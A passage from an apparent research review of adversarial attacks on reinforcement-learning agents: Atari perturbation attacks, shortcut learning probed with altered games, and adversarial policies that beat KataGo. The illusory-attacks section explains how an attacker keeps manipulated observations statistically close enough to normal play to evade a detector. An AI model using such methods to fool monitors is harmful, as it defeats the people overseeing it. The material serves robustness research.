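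SA-RL has to set one number for each input, and it finds a useful pattern of numbers by trial and error. This is manageable with 17 or even 111 inputs, but very slow with the 28,224 in an Atari observation.

### PA-AD: separating the plan from the pixels

Sun and colleagues made learned attacks work on Atari with a method called PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), which divides the job in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides how the victim's behaviour should change. An "actor" then uses the victim's weights to calculate the pixels that cause that change.

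Against a DQN victim, the director only picks a target action, from at most 18. The actor then searches within the budget for the image that gives that action the largest lead over the next-best one. Against a victim that samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director instead picks a direction, such as "more up, less fire", and the actor shifts the probabilities as far that way as the budget allows. After the victim acts, the director receives the negative of the victim's reward. It can therefore learn not to attack at some steps, and to use attacks at others to lead the victim into a trap.

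Sun and colleagues prove that at least one strongest attack lies at the outer edge of what the budget permits, and that a perfect director working with a perfect actor produces a strongest attack. However, training may not find the perfect director, and for randomised victims the actor solves its own problem only approximately.

The comparison below used the same DQN agents for every attack and averaged scores over 1,000 episodes. The four gradient attacks include the 2017 method of Huang and colleagues, and the table shows the most damaging of the four for each game.

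| Game | ε | No attack | Best of four gradient attacks | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |

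SA-RL did barely more damage than random noise, although it had as many training steps as PA-AD. PA-AD did the most damage in every game here and in six further tests on A2C agents. How much planning helped depended on the game. In Road Runner and Tutankham, PA-AD reduced the agent's score to zero. In Seaquest, it lowered the score by 33 points more than the best gradient attack did, but scores typically varied by more than 800 points between episodes. These budgets are also far smaller than those in most earlier experiments. In Pong, a gradient attack with a larger budget already lowers the score to −21, so planning there mainly lets an attacker do the same damage with a smaller change.

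On the simulated bodies, PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL in three of four cases, and cut Ant's score to −2,580. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL did more damage, cutting the score to −660 compared with −356 under PA-AD. In theory, both methods aim for the strongest possible attack, so PA-AD's training must have stopped short of it on HalfCheetah. A learned attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage. A stronger attack can do much more damage, even to agents trained to resist attacks. One such Ant agent scored 3,765 under SA-RL, the strongest attack known when its designers tested it, but 220 under PA-AD with the same budget.

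### The temporal attack of 2026

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) uses a transformer to generate each perturbation in a single pass from the recent frames, the victim's actions and the attacker's own past perturbations. The transformer looks back over several spans at once, by default 5, 10 and 20 steps, so that it can respond to the current frame while following a longer plan.

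Unlike SA-RL and PA-AD, which learn by attacking, the temporal attack learns from 40,000 recorded episodes of other attacks, including FGSM and random noise. Copying these would only reproduce their average quality, so the method also estimates each perturbation's advantage, meaning how much more long-term damage it does than the attacker could otherwise expect from that situation. Its code rescales each advantage A to A/(1 + λ|A|) to stop a few extreme estimates from dominating. With λ at 1, an advantage of 9 becomes 0.9, and one of 0.1 becomes about 0.09. During an attack, the method's transformer generates the perturbation that fits the highest advantage it predicts.

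The experiments covered six Atari games and agents trained by four algorithms. The table gives average scores for DQN agents in three of the games. In the black-box tests, the attacker's substitute agent had a different network design from the victim's.

| Game | No attack | White-box: FGSM | White-box: PA-AD | White-box: temporal | Black-box: FGSM | Black-box: PA-AD | Black-box: temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
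| Breakout | 356 | 34 | 46 | 7 | 118 | 98 | 28 |
| Pong | 20 | −20 | −21 | −21 | 18 | −10 | −18 |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 | 401 | 789 | 409 | 2,015 | 894 | 569 |

When the attacker had the victim's weights, the temporal attack was clearly better than FGSM in Breakout and about as good in the other two games. When the attacker didn't have the weights, the temporal attack was far better in all three. FGSM barely affected the Pong agent in this black-box test. It had transferred better between Huang and colleagues' agents, probably because those agents shared one network design.

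PA-AD did less damage than FGSM in two of the white-box tests, although it had beaten the same kind of attack in every comparison by Sun and colleagues. The 2026 paper attributes this to PA-AD looking only at the current state. That can't be the whole reason, since the strongest attack on a fixed agent without memory needs no history if the attacker can see the true state. Differences in training or budgets are at least as likely an explanation. Giving the attacker memory may still make a good attack easier to learn, or help it work on agents other than the one it was prepared on. The black-box scores fit the second possibility.

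The temporal attack also depends heavily on the examples it learns from. A DQN agent playing Qbert scored 17,891 without an attack. Its score fell to 237 when the attack had learned from recordings in which FGSM removed more than 80% of the score, but only to 5,021 when the attack had learned from random perturbations.

### Giving the agent a different goal

An attacker can pursue goals other than minimizing the victim's score. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) trained a perturbation network on a reward they chose. In Pong, the attacker earned one point of reward whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not the victim went on to win.

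Tretschk and colleagues placed a perturbation network in front of the victim's DQN and trained the pair as a single agent to pursue a new goal. They froze the victim's weights, so training could change only the perturbations. Training required access to those weights, but the finished network needed only one forward pass per frame to compute the perturbation. They report steering trained Pong agents towards the new goal with perturbations they describe as "quasi-perceptible". The enchanting attack leads an agent to one chosen image, whereas this attack uses a reward, which can describe a goal for the agent to pursue throughout the game.

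### What it costs to stay undetected

A limit on how much each pixel can change keeps a single frame looking normal, but the frames may still not make sense as a sequence. A monitoring program can detect a ball jumping backwards or a pole falling the wrong way, even if each image is plausible on its own. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) therefore limits how far an attack may change the statistics of everything the victim sees and does over an episode.

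They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For sequences x of observations and actions, it is

KL = average over normal play of log [P(x without attack) / P(x under attack)]

An illusory attack minimises the victim's return while keeping the statistical difference between sequences under attack and sequences in normal play within a chosen limit. If the limit is zero, the attack is "perfect". Every sequence is then exactly as likely under attack as in normal play, so no test can detect the attack better than guessing.

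In a one-step example, the game begins in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the victim must choose the action that suits the state. The right action earns 2 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, and a wrong action earns nothing. These rewards reproduce the returns that Franzmeyer and colleagues give. Without an attack, the victim's expected return is 1. An unrestricted attacker reduces it to 0 by always showing the wrong state, but the victim then sees state 1 two-thirds of the time instead of one-third and could notice the change after enough games.

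The perfect attacker always shows state 2 when the true state is 1, but shows state 1 only half the time when the true state is 2. The victim then sees state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as in normal play. It chooses correctly in half of the games that begin in state 2, so its return is 2/3 × 1/2 × 0.5 = 1/6. Staying undetectable reduces the damage this attacker does by a sixth.

In longer games, the perfect attack is to invent a whole episode. The attacker picks a false starting state and works out how the game would have continued from there, given the victim's actions. The victim then sees a consistent game that differs from the one it is playing. For this to work, the attacker must know the game's dynamics and be able to replace observations freely. The victim also must not see its rewards during play, since they could reveal the attack.

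Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on four control tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah, against victims with an automatic detector that raised false alarms in 3% of normal episodes. Conventional attacks did more damage, but the detector caught them nearly every time, while it rarely caught illusory ones. Illusory attacks scored higher when the attacker got no credit for episodes that the detector flagged. This scoring assumes that the victim has a safe fallback after an alarm, which many systems lack. Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks. They spotted conventional attacks easily but flagged illusory attacks about as often as normal play. Ten people are too few to establish that viewers can't tell illusory attacks from normal play.

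For Atari, the 2026 comparison gives a rough idea of how much damage an attack gives up when it must also keep the altered observations statistically close to normal play, as the PIA attack does. With full access to the DQN agents, PIA left scores of 35 in Breakout, −17 in Pong and 854 in Chopper Command, against 7, −21 and 409 for the temporal attack. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* attributes PIA's weaker results to that constraint. It also reports that the temporal attack evades two detectors, but both examine one state at a time, which makes them easier to evade than a check on whether a whole sequence obeys the rules of the game.

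## Do Atari agents learn the game, or only the version they trained on?

The attacks described so far require someone to tamper with what the agent observes. An Atari agent can also lose most of its score when its observations are accurate but the game has changed slightly. Researchers make such changes to find out what an agent has learned, because two agents that rely on different features of a game can play equally well until one of those features disappears.

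### Memorised button presses

Neither the Atari 2600 nor the original Arcade Learning Environment, the test bed for most Atari research, had a source of random numbers. Each game therefore began in the same state every time, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same outcome. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed how well a program could play by memorising a good sequence of button presses.

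A program called the Brute records the sequences of actions it has tried and the rewards that followed. Because the game always responds the same way to the same actions, one attempt is enough to know exactly how much reward a sequence produces. The Brute repeats the best sequence it has found and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. It doesn't need to interpret the image on the screen. After 50 million frames, it scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, though far less in three other games. In an earlier comparison with a different scoring protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

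### Sticky actions

To stop this, Machado and colleagues added "sticky actions" to the test bed. At each time step, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability ς and otherwise carries out the agent's new action. Their experiments used ς = 0.25. If an agent switches from "left" to "right" and keeps pressing "right", the switch then happens at once 75% of the time, one step late 19% of the time (0.25 × 0.75), and later than that 6% of the time. A memorised sequence with 20 changes of action has only about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of running exactly as planned.

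The table compares average scores with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's barely changed. But each DQN agent was tested under the same condition it trained in, so the table shows that DQN can learn without a deterministic game. It doesn't show how an agent trained in a deterministic game would cope with sticky actions. An experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to testing that. It used HyperNEAT, which evolves networks instead of training them by reinforcement learning. Networks that evolved to exploit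 determinism did much worse under mild randomness. Networks that evolved with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better when conditions varied.

Other ways of adding randomness had drawbacks. Some researchers began each test with a random number of idle steps, or from a position in a recorded human game. Everything after the start was still deterministic, so programs like the Brute still did well, and in Freeway the idle steps made no difference. Replacing some actions with random ones breaks a memorised sequence, but it can also make a good player fail. In Q*bert, one random jump can take the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent can stop jumping before the edge, and its previous jump is unlikely to repeat long enough to carry it over.

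Sticky actions randomize only the timing of the agent's actions. The colours, the rules and the behaviour of the computer-controlled characters stay the same as in training, so an agent can still rely on any regularity in them.

### Other modes of the same game

Many Atari games came with alternative modes and difficulty settings that change the speed, number or visibility of objects. The games' designers made these settings to entertain people, decades before anyone trained an agent on them, so they weren't designed to expose agents' weaknesses. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) used these settings for an early test of whether Atari agents generalise.

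The researchers trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default versions of four games, then tested the trained agents on other versions for 100 episodes each. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on each of those other versions. All scores are averages over five training runs.

| Game and change | Trained on the default version | Trained on the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, vehicles switch between two speeds | 15.8 | 29.9 |
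| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero, starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, bricks hidden until hit | 43 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, shields move | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, shields move and the player's ship is wider | 140 | 699 |
| Space Invaders, aliens hidden until hit | 179 | 518 |

The agents trained from scratch on a modified version are a control for its difficulty. A DQN agent trained on Space Invaders with moving shields scores 754, so that version isn't too hard for DQN to learn. The agent trained on the default version scores about a third as much when the shields move. When the ship is wider, the default-trained agent scores 140, roughly what random play earns in the ordinary game.

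Some comparisons are less informative. Even agents trained on Freeway's faster traffic averaged only 4.8 crossings, and with a harsher penalty for collisions they made none, so those versions may be too hard to learn in 50 million frames. The Hero scores varied widely between runs, with an average of 1,425 and a standard deviation of 1,755.

Farebrother and colleagues also tried two standard remedies for overfitting: dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, and an ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large weights. Both helped DQN learn more general features, which made further training on a new version considerably faster. This is a weaker result than playing the new version well without further training.

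### One filled line in Amidar

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made smaller changes to a single game. In Amidar, the player moves around a grid and scores the first time it covers each line segment, while avoiding five enemies. They wrote their own copy of the game so they could edit it, and trained an improved version of DQN on it. In their opening example, they filled in one segment before play began. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

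They tested agents in two kinds of unfamiliar situation. The first kind were situations an agent could have reached by acting differently. They created these by letting four people or another agent play the first 100 to 900 steps, or by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions. The second kind were situations no sequence of actions could produce, which they created by changing the starting board. They removed up to four enemies, shifted one enemy along its path, added a line segment, filled in one to four segments, or started the player somewhere else.

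The agent did worst when segments were filled in for it or the player's starting position was changed. It mostly stood still, and episodes often ended before it had covered a single segment. Its value estimates were about right in ordinary play, but in the unfamiliar situations it consistently overestimated future reward.

Witty and colleagues also trained separate agents on each altered board. These agents could learn four of the five boards, scoring between 74% and 94% of the original agent's score in the normal game. With enemies removed, they scored only 14%, so a low score on that board may reflect the altered game instead of poor generalisation.

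An agent that took 50 random actions at the start of every training game earned nearly twice as much reward as the original agent on the altered boards and from positions that people had reached. Training until the score stopped rising made generalisation slightly worse than stopping earlier. The gain from random starts suggests that the original agent failed partly because its training game was deterministic. This copy of Amidar always started in the same position, its enemies followed a fixed timetable, and its rules involved no chance, so the original agent may have learned something close to a fixed route. The result doesn't establish that agents trained with sticky actions would be equally fragile.

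### The Pong shortcut

Sticky actions can't stop the computer's paddle in Pong from following the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is still a good estimate of the ball's height.

To return the ball in Pong, an agent has to know roughly how high the ball is. It can get this from the ball itself or from the opponent's paddle, which usually follows the ball. During training, the two cues almost always lead to the same move, so the agent earns nearly the same reward whichever one it uses. Training therefore does little to make the network rely on the ball rather than the paddle.

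*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Delfosse and colleagues in which trained Pong agents lost much of their score when the opponent's paddle was hidden or stopped from moving. The agents had learned a shortcut. They relied on the opponent's paddle, which predicts the right action in training but isn't the reason the action is right.

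Blüml and colleagues created a version of Pong with a "lazy" opponent, whose paddle stands still while the ball is travelling towards the agent. Their program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory to tell which way it is moving, and keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height. The ball and the agent's paddle work as before. DQN's average score fell from 19 to −15, and four other algorithms ended between −13 and −18. The sixth, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, so not every algorithm learns the shortcut.

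### Why importance maps missed it

An importance map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. For agents trained on Pong with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles. One would expect this from an agent that plays Pong properly, since a good player might watch the opponent's paddle to aim away from it.

The map shows that the opponent's paddle matters, but not how the network uses it. An agent that aims past the paddle and one that uses it to locate the ball could produce the same map. Moving the paddle independently of the ball tells these agents apart, because only the second will then misjudge where the ball is.

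### HackAtari

The lazy opponent is one of more than 224 variations in HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games that Blüml and colleagues released in May 2025. The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while the game runs. Some variations recolour objects, and others stop cars, remove enemies or rearrange a level. Most are meant to make the game easier, or at least no harder. Earlier tests often used harder versions, so a lower score might have reflected only the extra difficulty.

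The main experiment tested six algorithms that learn from pixels on 17 games with 32 variations. Four were DQN and its relatives C51, M-DQN and i-DQN, and the others were PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic method designed to collect experience on many machines. Every algorithm lost a large part of its score on average. Blüml and colleagues report that all the agents had trained with sticky actions, so memorised button presses can't explain the results.

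They then chose one variation of each of 15 games and compared the agents with human volunteers. The table gives average scores for nine of these games before and after the change.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
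| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Bank Heist, two extra police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

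A change can also raise or lower the score that random play earns, so Blüml and colleagues subtract the random score before they compare the two versions:

change = [(altered score − random score there) − (original score − random score there)] / (original score − random score there)

By this measure IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms generally lost more.

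IMPALA's average across all the altered games nevertheless stayed above the human level, despite zeros in games such as Kangaroo and Seaquest. The average discards the best and worst quarters of the results, so those zeros have little effect on it. It also uses the human-normalised score, in which 100% is the score of a professional games tester, so an agent that starts at many times that level can lose most of its score and still be above it. In Breakout, IMPALA fell from about 10 times the professional's score to about 2.6 times. The professional's score also comes from the original game, even where an altered version makes points easier to earn. Replacing the hero of Asterix with his friend Obelix raises the score of random play from 219 to 2,063, and IMPALA's from 3,543 to 240,218.

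Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA may have held up better because of its network design or the way it gathers and corrects its training data. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. PPO used the standard DQN-style network according to the main text, but one like IMPALA's according to the appendix. If the appendix is right, the network alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since PPO did much worse with a similar one.

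### How fair is the comparison with people?

The volunteers, recruited online, each played one game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man.

The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people finished the study and 128 remained after exclusions, which leaves the figure of 134 unexplained. Either count gives about eight or nine people per game, so the averages are rough. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Seaquest without enemies runs from 6,836 to 17,288.

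The design favours the human players in two ways. They always played the original game first, so part of any improvement could come from practice, whereas the agents had stopped learning. The people also received instructions that the agents did not. The sample page for Freeway, for example, includes the message that all the cars have stopped.

The volunteers were also weak players of some of the games, so their scores had little room to fall. They averaged −15 in ordinary Pong, the same score that DQN got against the lazy opponent. In Boxing they were slightly behind in both versions. The changes didn't hurt beginners in these games, but that doesn't tell us whether people who play as well as the agents would keep their level. Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest provide better evidence, because people scored several times higher in the modified versions while the agents' scores fell almost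 to zero. Practice alone is unlikely to explain differences that large.

Ms. Pac-Man casts doubt on the claim that all 15 changes are simplifications. After subtracting the score from random play, the new maze cut the volunteers' score by about 37%, compared with 87% for IMPALA and 98% for PPO. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, since most players' scores had already begun to fall before the maze changed, or had learned safe routes that didn't carry over to the new maze. If the second explanation is right, the volunteers overfitted too, though less than the agents. The new maze may also be harder than the original.

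### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about objects. Some get images that mark where objects are and leave out the background, while others get a list of the objects' positions and sizes. All of them trained with PPO, but those given masked images trained for only 40 million frames instead of 200 million.

Turning the paddle and ball in Breakout red hardly affected an agent whose input was a binary mask, which marks only where objects are. Its score went from 259 to 256, while the pixel-based PPO agent fell from 391 to 4. The mask removes colours, so the agent that used it couldn't have learned to depend on them.

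Changes to how a game plays still caused large losses in most cases. SCoBots, which turns object properties into a decision tree, had the smallest overall drop of any agent, at 20%, and lost less than 30% of its score on 9 of the 15 games. But a list of objects in Pong still includes the opponent's paddle, whose vertical position matches the ball's, so an agent can follow the paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues had found this shortcut in both object-based and pixel-based agents.

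### Does failing an easier game mean the agent learned the wrong thing?

Blüml and colleagues argue that if an agent had learned the skills a game requires, it would keep its score when the game became easier. Since the agents' scores collapsed, they conclude that the agents had picked the right actions for the wrong reasons. This argument assumes that a change that makes the game easier for people also makes it easier for the agent. A person finds Freeway easier when the cars stop, but for an agent trained only on moving traffic, the screen is then unlike any in its training. The agent may fail because its network's output for such a screen is arbitrary, even if it had used the right features in ordinary play. In the Amidar experiments of Witty and colleagues, the agent did worst on the boards that its network represented least like anything from training.

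Some variations also remove the agent's source of points. In Kangaroo, the player can score by punching monkeys, collecting fruit or reaching her baby. According to Blüml and colleagues, agents tend to fight the monkeys rather than rescue the baby. Removing the monkeys takes away the way these agents learned to score. The game's designers wanted the player to rescue the baby, but training rewarded only points, which punches also earn. The failure in Kangaroo therefore reflects a narrow strategy and perhaps a badly chosen reward, which is a different fault from using the wrong cue to locate a ball.

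The argument is stronger when a change affects one suspected cue and leaves the rest of the task alone. The lazy opponent in Pong is such a change. The agent's task stays the same, the shortcut predicts which change will hurt, and IMPALA's small loss shows that an agent can play well on the altered screen. In Breakout, PPO scored 413 with all the bricks coloured red, compared with 391 in the original, but only 4 with the paddle and ball coloured red. The network can evidently tolerate some unfamiliar images, but it depends on how the paddle and ball look. It is less clear than in Pong that the agent learned the wrong thing, because the colour of the paddle and ball never changed in training and the agent had no way to discover that it didn't matter.

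For the other games, it would help to train new agents on the altered versions to check what score is possible, as both Farebrother and colleagues and Witty and colleagues did with theirs. Blüml and colleagues trained agents only on the originals and used human scores to judge difficulty. If a new PPO agent could learn Kangaroo without monkeys, the zero in the table would be a failure to generalise. If it also scored zero, the altered game would be hard for PPO to learn, even if people find it easy.

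## How does a weak opponent beat a superhuman Go program?

Researchers had to edit the game to put an Atari agent in an unfamiliar situation. In a two-player game, an opponent can create unfamiliar situations using only legal moves. An adversarial policy can win this way without being good at the game.

### Blockers that never stand up

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed this with simulated bodies in MuJoCo. The victims were agents from earlier work that had learned by self-play to wrestle, take penalty kicks in football, or run past a blocker. Each had trained for at least 680 million time steps. The adversary trained against a frozen victim for 20 million, less than 3% as many. It received a reward only at the end of each game and had no access to the victim's weights.

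In the running game, one humanoid tries to cross a line and the other tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's observations with fixed values from a typical start.

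| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner played worse when it couldn't see an ordinary blocker but became almost unbeatable when it couldn't see the adversary, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Odd behaviour alone wasn't enough, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

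The attack did less well in wrestling, where a player who falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, fewer than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, which gave it fewer joint positions for influencing the victim's observations. None of these victims was superhuman, so the experiments did not show whether a much stronger agent would fail in the same way.

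### Exploitability

For a victim v in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, exploitability is

exploitability(v) = max over all opponents a of u(a, v) − u*

Here u(a, v) is the average result of opponent a against v, and u* is the average result for the same side when both players play perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, u* is 0.5 by symmetry. A perfect Go program then has an exploitability of 0, and one that some opponent can always beat has an exploitability of 0.5.

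Nobody can calculate the maximum for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. But one successful adversary gives a lower bound, as does a learned attack on observations. If an adversary wins 97% of its games, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.47. If it wins 60%, the exploitability could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.5. An adversary that fails to win gives no useful bound.

A stronger Go program would also beat the victim, so high exploitability doesn't show that a weak player can win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. They also tracked how much computation the adversary used, to rule out an attack that amounts to training KataGo for longer.

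### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating when they ran their main experiments in 2022. They had grey-box access, so they could run the network on any position. The adversary's network was much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers compared with KataGo's 40, and it started from random weights.

KataGo learns by self-play. The adversary instead played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. If it had also learned from KataGo's turns, it would have learned to imitate KataGo.

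A random network loses every game to a strong program, which gives it little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, which the project publishes. When the adversary won more than half its games, they moved it on to a later version. Once it could beat the newest network playing without search, they gradually increased the victim's search, eventually to 131,072 visits per move. Like KataGo, the adversary was also trained to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, which helps it learn from lost games.

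### A search that uses the victim's replies

KataGo's tree search decides which line to examine next by giving each possible move c a score. In slightly simplified form, this is

score(c) = V(c) + α × p(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move c, and p(c) is the probability the network gives c. N is the number of positions in the tree from the current one onwards, n(c) is the number of those that follow c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours likely moves that the search has explored little.

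Suppose α is 1 and N is 101. Move A has a value of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 80 positions examined, so its score is 0.6 + 0.5 × 10/81 = 0.66. Move B has a value of 0.5, a probability of 0.3 and 10 positions examined, so its score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 10/11 = 0.77. B has the higher score, so the search examines it next.

An ordinary search chooses the opponent's moves with the same formula, applied from the opponent's side, using probabilities from the program's own network. It therefore assumes that the opponent plays the way the program does, which is correct in self-play but wrong for an adversary facing KataGo. Wang and colleagues kept the formula for the adversary's turns, but on the victim's turns their search samples a move from the probabilities that the victim's network gives for the position.

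Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins if the victim ignores it and loses if the victim defends. An ordinary search soon finds the defence and gives the trap a value near 0. But if the victim's network gives a probability of 0.9 to moves that ignore the trap, the adversarial search values the trap at about 0.9, so the adversary plays it.

This search assumes that the victim always plays its network's first choice, which isn't true of a victim that searches. A more accurate version runs a full search for the victim at each of its turns, but this multiplies the compute needed by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues used the faster version for most of their results, with 600 visits per move for the adversary. Giving the adversary more visits didn't help, which suggests that its strategy doesn't depend on looking far ahead.

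### The early pass

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Under the computer rules in these experiments, each player then scores a point for every stone on the board that is theirs and every empty point in areas that touch only their stones.

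The first adversary took one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. Human players would usually agree that those stones were lost and remove them before counting. The computer rules leave them on the board, and an empty area that borders both players' stones counts for neither side. KataGo passed before capturing the stones, and the adversary then passed too and won with the points from its corner.

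The result seems to be more than a dispute over scoring. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, none more often than the rules used in these games, and the network receives the rules as part of its input. They had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo end games the way people do.

The network's estimates were also wrong. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, when it was one move from losing by about 86.

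The pass adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo's network. It won 15% of games when KataGo used 8 search visits per move and none when KataGo used 32 or more. A hand-written rule against passing early also stopped the adversary completely. The attack therefore did not work against KataGo as people normally run it.

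### The ring

Wang and colleagues added the rule against early passing and repeated the attack. The new adversary learned to capture a large group of stones that forms a closed loop.

The adversary first places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo dominates. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds this ring with a looser one of its own. KataGo plays elsewhere instead of rescuing its ring. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

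A strong Go player on the team analysed one of these games. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10, because the adversary opened badly. At move 20, the adversary began a square of four stones that looked lost, and from move 74 it started to surround the ring of KataGo stones around that square. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189. According to the analysis, even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the saving move. KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture.

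David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network miscounts the liberties of a ring of stones. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so few people had reason to test how Go programs handle them.

### Win rates and cost

The table gives the ring adversary's results against KataGo without the rule on passing. The adversary had 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
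|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. Search clearly helps the victim, but the last two rows come from only 50 games each, so the fall from 82% to 72% could be chance. Those two rows also used different numbers of parallel search threads, 10 and then 1,024, and more threads tend to weaken a program that has a fixed number of visits.

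Another test gave KataGo more search in positions where it had its last chance to save the game. Ten of these positions came from games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier adversary. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The final adversary set traps that were harder to detect by searching. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

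The attack tends to win or lose by a large margin. *Cyclic attack*, the team's page of game records, includes eight games against KataGo at ten million visits. On a board of 361 points, the adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. If KataGo's ring escapes, the adversary has usually given up most of the board for nothing.

Training the ring adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Training the KataGo network had taken at least 15,881, so the attack used about 14% as much compute. Most of the adversary's compute went on running KataGo's own search during the later stages of training. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of the compute used to train KataGo, already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo with the rule on passing. The adversary played about 1 million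 games in training, compared with 57 million for KataGo.

### Other programs

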